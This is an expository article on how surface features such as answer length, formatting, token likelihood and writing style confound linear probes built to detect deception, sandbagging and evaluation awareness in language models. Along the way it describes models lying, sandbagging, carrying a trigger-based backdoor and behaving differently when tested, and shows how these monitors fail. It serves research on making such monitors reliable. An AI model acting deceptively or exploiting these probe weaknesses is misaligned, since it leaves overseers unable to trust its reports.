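# Controlling surface confounds when probing language models for honesty or deception

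## What a probe measures and what a confound is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. At each layer, every token has its own vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in large models. This vector is the model's activation for that token at that layer. A good lie reads like an honest answer, so researchers who want to know whether a model is being honest examine its activations as well as its text, usually with a probe.

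*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between a system's activations and target features, within limits on the form of the mapping. To build one for honesty, a researcher collects transcripts, labels each as honest or deceptive, records the activations at a layer and fits a classifier that predicts the label. Most such classifiers are linear, meaning they multiply each coordinate by a weight and add up the results. This restriction guards against memorization, because a very flexible probe can memorize even random labels, and its success then reveals little about the layer.

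Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, and two honest answers give (1, 2) and (3, 2) while two deceptive answers give (4, 3) and (6, 3). The simplest probe is the difference in means. The honest average is (2, 2) and the deceptive average is (5, 3), so the difference is (3, 1). With these values as weights, a new activation of (5, 2) scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17, compared with 5 and 11 for the honest answers and 15 and 21 for the deceptive ones. Logistic regression finds the weights and offset that make the training labels most probable. It adds the offset to the weighted sum to get z, then converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). With illustrative weights of 1 and 0.5 and an offset of −5, the activation (5, 2) gives z = 1 and a probability of deception of about 0.73.

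A researcher can also use the same vector as a steering direction, adding it to the activations while the model runs to change what the model does. Adding (3, 1) to the honest activation (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3), the same point as one of the deceptive answers. The researcher would have to run an experiment to find out whether this makes the model deceive.

Papers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two deceptive texts score 15 and 9 and two honest texts score 11 and 5, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on truth probes, cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting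 honest and deceptive instructions, and 0.374 for a case of prompted deception. In that case the probe's scores still tracked something, but in the wrong direction, since reversing their sign would give 0.626.

### Four things a "deception probe" might detect

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, fitted truth probes to a published collection of Wikipedia statements, half true and half false. Whether a statement is false does not depend on who makes it, and a model that has its facts wrong can assert a false one without being dishonest.

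To lie, a speaker must also believe that the statement is false. What a language model believes is disputed, and in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) stipulate that a model's default belief is whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Under this definition, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and says that Hollywood staged the Moon landing is lying, even though it is only staying in character.

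It is less clear whether the model also intends to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They exclude errors, hallucinations and even known falsehoods that lack this intent, and they regard role-play as ambiguous. A speaker can also intend to mislead without saying anything false. Berger's example is the witness in *Bronston v. United States*, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it hid the personal accounts that he had also held. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of Berger's truth probes flagged 84 percent of lies but only 54 percent of misleading answers that contained no falsehood. It also flagged 23 percent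 of honest answers.

A probe can also detect text that is about deception, such as an accurate summary of a fraud trial, which describes forgery and cheating but misleads nobody. Researchers rarely want to build a monitor for such text, but they can build one by accident if the deceptive half of the training data discusses deception more than the honest half does.

Some of these targets are also harder to label than others. We can check whether a statement is false in an encyclopedia, but labeling an intention requires a claim about the model's goals, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the available examples support such claims. They mention a model that researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may be trying to make Alice believe something, or it may have acquired a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead. Readers of a paper on "deception probes"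 therefore need to check how the researchers labeled the examples, because the labels determine what the probe learned to predict.

### Brain scans and the definition of a confound

Neuroscientists faced this kind of problem first. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, describe four stages of fMRI decoding: the researcher selects voxels, assembles their values on each trial into a labeled vector, trains a classifier on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, describes a study in which Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on scans of people looking at gratings tilted to 45 or 135 degrees. When the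 participants later saw both gratings superimposed, the classifier identified which one they were attending to with nearly 80 percent accuracy. A linear probe uses the same procedure, with coordinates of a language model's activations in place of voxels. According to Ivanova and colleagues, machine learning adopted the method from neuroscience.

Gessell and colleagues illustrate the weak point with a thought experiment. A neuroscientist shows participants pictures of living and non-living things, trains a classifier to tell the brain scans apart, and concludes that she has found how the brain represents living things. After she dies and her notes are lost, a colleague finds the scans and pictures and notices that everything in one group is small and everything in the other is large. The colleague trains a classifier for size, which succeeds just as well because it is the same classifier with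 different names for its outputs.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, call a variable a confound if the researcher is mainly interested in something else, the variable is correlated with the target, and the brain scans carry information about it. Their example is classifying people as men or women from brain structure. Size is a confound here because men's brains are on average about 15 percent larger, so a classifier can succeed on size alone and reveal nothing about the local differences that may be of interest. The same conditions apply to language models. Answer length, for example, can confound a probe only if honest and deceptive answers differ in length and the layer under study encodes length.

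The condition about interest makes the definition depend on the researcher's purpose. As Snoek and colleagues put it, "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". If the goal is only to predict, any variable that helps is welcome. In a brain-computer interface, for example, accuracy matters more than knowing its source. But a researcher who claims that the brain represents the target has to rule out alternative explanations. Weiskopf draws a similar distinction, noting that a neural signature could predict deception well enough to serve in court without tracking how the brain implements the intent to deceive.

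Confounds that would spoil the interpretation of an honesty probe are likely to spoil its predictions too, so they matter even to a company that only wants an alarm for dishonest output. Snoek and colleagues accept that a classifier used only for prediction can rely on a confound, provided that the association also holds in the population where the classifier will be used. Lies in a training set may be long merely because of how somebody worded the prompts. Nothing guarantees that lies will also be long in deployment, and developers have the fewest examples of the dangerous cases.

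Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a feature s as I(s; r)/H(s). The entropy H(s) measures the uncertainty about s, and the mutual information I(s; r) measures how much of that uncertainty r removes. In their example, red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not, so a response that encodes only color appears sensitive to ripeness. To control for color, they hold it fixed as a second feature n and compute I(s; r | n)/H(s | n). Among green apples alone, the color response carries no information about ripeness, so the ratio is zero.

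If every red apple is ripe and every green one is unripe, color leaves no uncertainty about ripeness, so both terms in the formula are zero and the ratio is 0/0. Separating the two features then requires other apples, such as ripe green ones, because no statistic computed on the original apples can do it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes this situation for probes trained only on examples that call for truthful answers, where the true answer and the answer the task prescribes never differ.

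### The decoder's dictum

Decoding studies often end with the claim that a brain region represents whatever the classifier predicted. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, as Gessell and colleagues report, call the principle behind such claims the decoder's dictum: successful decoding is strong evidence about the information that the patterns represent. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish information that a state carries, information in a usable format and information that the system actually uses. With these distinctions the inference looks like this:

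1. A linear classifier predicts the target from activity patterns that it did not see in training.
2. So the patterns carry information about the target.
3. Since a linear classifier can extract this information, other parts of the system could extract it too.
4. So the system uses the information, and the patterns represent the target.

A confound undermines an early step in interpreting a probe, the claim that an activation carries information about deception. If deceptive answers in a dataset tend to be longer, an activation that encodes only length carries statistical information about deception in that dataset, but the rest of the argument depends on the information being about deception itself. The claim that the information is in a usable format is easier to defend. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) notes that downstream neurons could plausibly read out linearly decodable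 information in a single step. Ivanova and colleagues caution that most transformations between a language model's layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe is an imperfect stand-in for the next layer.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein object that even after successful decoding, a gap remains between the information the decoder uses and the information the brain represents. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, explain how this can happen. A decoding study treats the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, but the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain. If a neuron's firing rate never influences anything else, it is not part of the neural code, no matter how well an observer can guess the stimulus from it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study in which the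 category of a seen object could be decoded from much of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted how people categorized it. They note that a probe's accuracy in a language model likewise does not necessarily track how much the information matters for the model's behavior.

How far the dictum holds depends on what "represent" means. Baker and colleagues describe a permissive sense in which any state that carries information about something represents it, as a heart rate represents excitement. In this sense the dictum is nearly true by definition, and it is little help in judging whether a model is lying. For the stronger sense, Hu and colleagues recommend intervening on the information, by removing or changing it, and checking whether behavior changes as predicted. This tests whether the model uses the information, but it doesn't remove the confound. Removing a direction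 that mixes deception with length may well change behavior, and the experimenter still has to find out which of the two was responsible.

### Where language models differ from brains

An fMRI voxel of 3 × 3 millimeters in the primary visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, according to de-Wit and colleagues, and the scanner adds noise. A network's activations can be read coordinate by coordinate, without measurement error. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks because researchers can observe and manipulate them perfectly. Researchers can't change the size of a participant's brain, but they can shorten an answer or put it under a different instruction, then run the model again with no memory of the first attempt. Controls that are difficult or impossible with people are therefore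 easy to run on a model.

Measuring activations exactly doesn't remove a confound, and may make it easier for a probe to detect. Scanner noise can hide a faint difference between two classes of pictures in a brain imaging study, but a probe can find a faint difference between two classes of text as long as the model's layers preserve it. Neuroscientists often have the advantage of more reliable labels, because they know for certain whether the participant saw a face or a house.

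Rewriting works best against surface confounds, which a program can compute from the text without understanding it, such as length, layout or the frequency of a word. Other confounds concern meaning, such as whether an answer obeys an instruction or agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the model receives a sum, 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer is in square brackets, "[11]". A probe that rates "[11]" as more honest may be responding to whether the answer obeys the instruction. If every item asks for square brackets, the probe may equally be responding to the brackets themselves. Adding items that ask for round brackets would distinguish these two explanations. Even then, a short script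 could score obedience by comparing the brackets with the request, but no such script could score obedience to an instruction to answer tactfully.

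## How length, formatting and word frequency enter a probe

Suppose that lies in a training set are longer than honest answers and that the layer under study encodes length. How much of the length ends up in the probe depends on how the researcher fits it. For the difference in means, the amount follows from a short calculation. Write each activation as

x = y·a + c·b + noise

where y is +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one, c is the value of the confound, and the vectors a and b are the effects of deception and of the confound on the activation. If the noise averages out, the deceptive examples have the mean a + b × (their average c), and the honest examples have the mean −a + b × (their average c). Subtracting gives

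difference in means = 2a + b × (average c of deceptive − average c of honest)

The term 2a is the shift from honest to deceptive, which the researcher wants. The remaining term is the confound's effect multiplied by its imbalance between the classes, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the noise but doesn't change the confound term.

Pairing helps with some confounds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that on paired data, subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. An honest and a deceptive answer to the same question share a topic, so the topic cancels, but if each lie is ten words longer than its honest partner, the difference in length remains.

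### A constructed example

In a simple example, activations have only two coordinates. Deception y is +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and length c is +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. The two agree in 90 percent of cases, so most lies are long and most honest answers are short. The first coordinate is 2c and the second is y, each plus independent noise of variance 1. The average of c is 0.8 among lies and −0.8 among honest answers, a difference of 1.6. The difference in means between lies and honest answers is therefore 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second.

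With these weights, an answer's score is 6.4c + 2y plus noise. Changing a short answer to a long one raises the score by 12.8, while changing an honest answer to a deceptive one raises it by only 4. To get the AUROC, we compare a random lie with a random honest answer:

- In 81 percent of pairs the lie is long and the honest answer short, and the probe ranks them correctly more than 99 percent of the time.
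- In 18 percent they are equally long, and it is right 77 percent of the time.
- In 1 percent the lie is the shorter one, and it is right 5 percent of the time.

The weighted average is 0.95. If we test the same probe on data where length is balanced, the shares become 25, 50 and 25 percent and the AUROC drops to 0.65. If we reverse the correlation, so that 90 percent of lies are short, the shares become 1, 18 and 81 percent and the AUROC falls to 0.19.

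| Classifier | Lies mostly long (as in training) | Length balanced | Lies mostly short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, weights (3.2, 2) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Fisher discriminant, weights (1.31, 2) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Second coordinate only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Length of the text only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A probe on the second coordinate alone scores 0.92 in all three settings, so the information about deception is equally good in each. But a researcher who tests only on held-out examples from the original data will pick the worse probe, because it scores 0.95 on them and the second-coordinate probe scores 0.92.

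### How logistic regression differs

The Fisher discriminant in the table is closely related to logistic regression. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which here means dividing each weight by the within-class variance of its coordinate. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. The constructed classes are not Gaussian, so logistic regression would produce slightly different weights, but it would also give length less weight than deception.

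The Fisher discriminant gives length less weight because some lies are short and some honest answers are long. These exceptions raise the within-class variance of the first coordinate to 2.44, compared with 1 for the second, which lowers the weight for length from 3.2 to 1.31. If every lie were long and every honest answer short, both variances would be 1 and the Fisher discriminant would give no protection, since its weights would be the same as the difference in means, (4, 2).

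Activations have thousands of coordinates, and many probes train on a few hundred examples, so some direction will usually separate the training classes perfectly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that in this case, as the penalty on large weights vanishes, a logistic probe tends toward the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction can be far from the difference in means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained both kinds of probe to predict whether a model will follow its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the user when the two conflict. Both separated the outcomes cleanly, but the absolute cosine similarity between their directions averaged 0.069 across layers, on a scale where 1 means the same line and 0 means perpendicular.

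Logistic regression isn't necessarily a safer choice than the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark describe a feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the feature's interference, while the difference in means still points along truth. However, the difference in means depends on the scale of the coordinates. Much of Gemma 3's activation variance is in a single coordinate, and *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that without normalization the separation between two opposite prompts collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

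### Length

A language model has to process word order, so its activations carry traces of each token's position. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, recorded activations while models summarized sentences, then used those activations to predict how many tokens the model had generated so far. In Llama 2 7B, the output of the second layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, explained 95 to 99 percent of the variance in this count, depending on the prompt. The predictor was a small nonlinear network, so a linear probe might do less well.

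A linear probe can also predict the length of text the model has not yet written. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained one on the last token of the prompt to predict the length of the answer. On math word problems with Llama 3.1 8B, always guessing the median gave an average error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. A regression on the length and wording of the prompt reached 50.5, about half of the improvement. Moving a deception probe to the end of the prompt therefore doesn't stop it from picking up the length of the answer.

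Averaging activations over an answer doesn't remove the effect of its length. Suppose the activation at token t contains a component t·p, which grows with position. At the last token of an answer with T tokens, this component is T·p. Its average over the whole answer is (T + 1)/2 · p, which is about half as large but still grows with the answer's length. Averaging over only the first ten tokens would give 5.5·p for every answer that is at least ten tokens long, though those activations could still encode the answer's planned length.

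Whether these surface features harm a probe depends on the data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated hallucination detectors. But length can predict the label while contributing little to the probe. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.664, while a probe on activations reached 0.894. The probe still scored 0.881 when responses were compared only with others in the same tenth of the length distribution.

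A detector's score can correlate with length simply because both are related to whether the answer is correct. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how confident a model was in the first token of its answer, and found lower confidence for longer answers. Wrong answers were both longer and less confident. Once they held correctness fixed, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of trivia questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where some sensitivity to length remained.

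The evidence is weaker for deception. *Rift* (2026) compared honest prompts with longer prompts that asked for lies, using a measure of how many dimensions the activations spread over. When the honest prompts were padded to equal length with repeated "Note:" tokens, the measure still separated all 20 pairs. The ratio between the two conditions fell from 1.489 to 1.326, so length explained part of the gap. The paper attributes the rest to deception, but only the prompts for lying were role-play instructions, which could also produce the difference. The test also covered only 20 geographical facts and one small model.

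### Formatting

Chat models receive each conversation inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In a study of lie detectors, von Klinski and colleagues built one truth probe from bare statements about cities and Spanish words, and another from the same statements inside the assistant's turn. They tested both on answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave either as itself or in a role such as a flat-earther or an astrologer. The probe without the template scored 0.628 and the one with it scored 0.899. We can't attribute the whole improvement to the template, because the second probe also used the marker that ends the turn instead of the last token of the statement.

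Almost any text before a statement may change the direction that a probe learns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) put two control prompts before the statements, neither of which asked for a judgment of truth. In most layers, the truth directions trained with these prompts had low cosine similarity with those trained without a prompt. Yet they transferred to other tasks about as well as the directions trained without a prompt, so a change in direction does not by itself show that a probe has failed.

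Punctuation matters because models tend to store information about a clause at the token that ends it. Marks and Tegmark therefore took their activations from the period at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Using a shared period avoids this problem, but if honest answers ended in periods and deceptive ones in exclamation marks, a probe could separate them by punctuation instead of honesty.

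In multiple-choice data, the answer symbol can be a confound, just as the last word can in other data. If "A" is usually the honest choice, a probe on that token can succeed by recognizing the letter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* prevents this by randomizing the codes that the model uses for its answers, so that no symbol consistently goes with the truth. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, where probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero. Because the codes were random, the symbols cannot explain either result. We would expect a probe that had learned which answer the model gives to score near zero when the model gives false answers.

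Von Klinski and colleagues also tested two published probes, each of which is the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after a single question, such as whether the model is a helpful AI. With only one pair, everything that distinguishes the two words becomes part of the probe's direction. These probes scored 0.549 and 0.196 on the role-play test, the two lowest scores in the comparison. The low scores are consistent with interference from the words, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

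### Word frequency and likelihood

A text's likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to it. Likelihood is related to word frequency, since common words are often more probable, but it is not strictly a surface feature because computing it takes a language model. A model trained on mostly accurate text also tends to assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones. For Llama 2 70B, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

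*The Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes could pick up likelihood instead of truth by training them on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes were accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, but worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. A probe can therefore track likelihood instead of truth if its training data allow it. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized better, which suggests that the models encode something about truth beyond likelihood.

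Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing detectors after reversing the usual correlation between truth and likelihood. They showed the model several questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, until a false answer to the next question was more likely than the true one. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on contrasting honest and dishonest instructions fell to 0.399, while the two trained on plain and negated statements still scored 0.982 and 1.000. This fits Marks and Tegmark's findings, since negation breaks the usual link between truth and likelihood. However, the scoring rule changes what the prompt asks for as well as what is likely, so the low scores could also come from probes that respond to the request.

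Token probability alone is not a particularly strong sign of deception. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied deception that arose without any instruction to lie, and tried to detect it from the average probability of the tokens in a response. For two of three models, this worked less well than asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct. Token probability worked better for the third model on one benchmark, but only 33 of that model's responses on the benchmark counted as deceptive.

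There is less direct evidence about word frequency. Marks and Tegmark controlled for it by sampling the wrong countries in their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that "China" was as common in one class as in the other. The effect of a single word can be hard to separate from its meaning. In the study by Merzouk and colleagues, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by about 73 tokens on average when Qwen3 4B wrote "Wait". The probe may have detected that the model was about to reconsider, or it may just have had a large weight on that token, and the authors note that their comparison cannot distinguish these explanations.

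### Which tokens to average

A probe that gives one score per response needs a rule for combining tokens, called a pooling rule. An informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B shows how this rule can interact with formatting. The experimenter trained probes on 287 role-play dialogues, some honest and some deceptive, and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses. In the deceptive responses, the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response, and another used only the final four tokens. The experimenter then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer, and scored the replacements.

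| Pooling | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95 percent interval from 0.350 to 0.448. After correction of an error in how the training dialogues were assembled, the difference was 0.395. The pooling rule therefore needs to be reported along with the layer and the type of classifier, because a replication with another pooling rule may reach the opposite conclusion about formatting.

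The experiment gives weaker evidence about what caused the inverted score of 0.221, because the fixed sentence removed both the response's layout and the model's reasoning, which contained the evidence for calling the response deceptive. In exploratory tests, stripping only the formatting tags made no meaningful difference, and on Gemma 2 9B the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-response score. The labels were also confounded with the question's source dataset, which alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.946.

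Pooling, the way a probe combines tokens, usually matters less than some other choices. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6 percent of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompts in the training data, far more than to pooling.

### Text-only baselines

A simple way to look for surface confounds is to leave out the language model. The researcher trains a classifier on features of the text alone and checks how well it predicts the same labels. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, in a version that pairs each of 790 questions with a true and a false answer. Their classifier, SURFACE6, is a logistic regression on six features of the answer:

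- the number of negation words
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the share of words that are distinct

SURFACE6 never receives the question, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9 percent. Most of this came from its two negation features, without which the AUROC dropped to 0.592. Negation is related to truth here because the correct response to a misconception is often "No", but a probe trained on this benchmark could still learn to detect denials and appear to detect truth. The problem is worse in HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and SURFACE6 scored 0.973.

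The researchers then cleaned TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the surface differences, refitting the classifier each time, and restoring pairs where this did no harm. On the remaining 476 pairs, SURFACE6 had an AUROC of 0.528. They then trained linear probes on frozen representations from nine models, using either the full or the cleaned benchmark. They tested the probes on 131 new pairs with the surface cues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and negated and the true ones were short positive statements.

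When trained on the full benchmark, the classifier on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer 26.7 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Cleaning the benchmark raised its accuracy to 45.0 percent, and accuracy for SmolLM2 1.7B rose from 42.7 to 63.4 percent. Five of the nine models improved significantly. A random selection of 476 pairs gave Llama no such gain, so the smaller dataset did not cause the improvement. On 131 other pairs with naturally written answers, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine models.

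This is good evidence that linear classifiers on a model's representations learn surface cues when a benchmark offers them. The problem can also stay hidden, since the classifiers trained on the full benchmark looked fine on the natural answers. Cleaning didn't solve everything, because Llama's 45.0 percent is still no better than guessing, and a classifier that looks only at answers can miss cues that also depend on the question.

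Other studies use word counts as the baseline, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the rest. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for this baseline on toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes on activations. But the baseline did significantly worse than the probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which trained both on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the moment when a model's reasoning commits it to deceiving, word counts performed near chance while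 activations carried useful signal.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares its best probe, which scored 0.97, with a surface-feature classifier that scored 17 points lower, rather than with chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a general rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text-only baseline.

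The rule is a sensible check on claims about what activations add, but the gap between a probe's score and the baseline's does not show what the probe uses. In the constructed example, a classifier given only text length scores 0.90 on the original data. The probe on the second coordinate does not use length at all and beats this baseline by 0.02, while the difference-in-means probe depends mostly on length and beats it by 0.05. Ranking the probes by this gap alone would favor the one that fails when the correlation changes.

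A strong baseline is a good reason for suspicion because it shows that surface features could have produced the probe's score, but it doesn't show that they did. Length predicts deception in 90 percent of these examples, so a classifier that uses length and one that detects deception would give mostly the same answers. To find out whether the probe depends on length or deception, the researcher needs examples where length predicts the wrong label.

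## Probes that read format, style or authorship

Rewriting existing texts is one way to get examples where a surface feature predicts the wrong label. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) changed the format of prompts to study evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model detects that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could behave well only during tests, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

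Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two also look different. A benchmark question usually has a fixed layout, such as a problem followed by four lettered options, while users write however they like. Devbunova treated purpose and format as separate variables and collected prompts for all four combinations:

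- benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning (evaluation, benchmark format)
- opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot (deployment, free form)
- ShareGPT messages after a rewrite into benchmark format (deployment, benchmark format)
- opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue (evaluation, free form)

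Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the messages by the reasoning they required, then rewrote those that suited a benchmark, for example as questions with exactly four options. Its instructions were to preserve the task, leave the correct option unmarked and avoid any suggestion of a test.

A probe could also have used length to tell ShareGPT messages from benchmark questions, since their median lengths were 113 and 248 characters. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and matched each bin with an equal number of ShareGPT messages in the same length range, which produced two sets of 1,076 prompts with similar lengths. The other prompts were not matched this way, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer while the MuTual lines are shorter.

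The probe was a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Standard training used only benchmark questions and free-form user messages, the usual contrast in this literature. Paired training used all four sets, so each label appeared in both formats. The table gives the percentage of each set that the probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
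|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Tone does not explain the standard probe's errors. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in an academic tone but left them in free form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek-V3 had added answers to some of the first batch of rewrites, which hid part of the effect of the multiple-choice format. The probe flagged only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites with those answers left in, and 94 or 95 percent once they were removed.

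Whether these are errors depends on the labels. People rarely send an assistant a bare question with four answer options, so it is reasonable for a model to treat such a prompt as a test. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the probe follows layout than that the model is unaware of being tested, and Devbunova does not claim that the model is unaware.

### What the paired probe learned

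With paired training, format no longer predicts the label, and the probe's error rate on rewritten messages drops from 94.5 to 7.2 percent. Devbunova concludes that the probe has learned the context. This conclusion is less certain than it appears, because the test prompts were a held-out fifth of the same four sets. All the deployment prompts started out as ShareGPT messages and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognize the source. The 100 percent result for MuTual suggests that it did. Devbunova describes the MuTual lines as an approximation of an evaluation, and the first line of a dialogue, separated from its test, contains little that would reveal a test.

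AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety. The probes also classified all 920 prompts from these collections as deployment, whichever way Devbunova had trained them. A probe that had learned to recognize evaluations in general would probably have classified some of them as evaluations. Paired training left a signal that separates the four sets without relying on format, but it is unclear how much that signal has to do with being tested.

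Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts but asked the models directly instead of probing them. The best AUROC across 32 runs with different models was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, because it sorted them by format, as the standard probe did.

Their probes did better on a different task, detecting whether a prompt comes from a stage when developers are watching. They trained the probes on the original prompts and tested them on reworded ones. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even though the rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. The signal therefore survives rewording, but exchanging the formats of the two classes, as Devbunova did, is a harder test.

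Comparing the user messages before and after the rewrite showed that the standard probe was responding to format. It classified none of them as evaluation in free form and 94.5 percent in benchmark format, although the rewrite was meant to leave the request unchanged.

### Changes of style

Papers on deception probes report AUROCs above 0.96. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined what happens to such scores when the style of the text changes. The study used four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers, and a logistic probe read the final token of the response. On this neutral data, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

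Kumar then tested the probes on eight other styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar also trained new probes on the neutral data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four.

| Training data and test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, tested on neutral | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral, tested on eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
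| Neutral and four styles, tested on four others | 0.979 | 0.983 |

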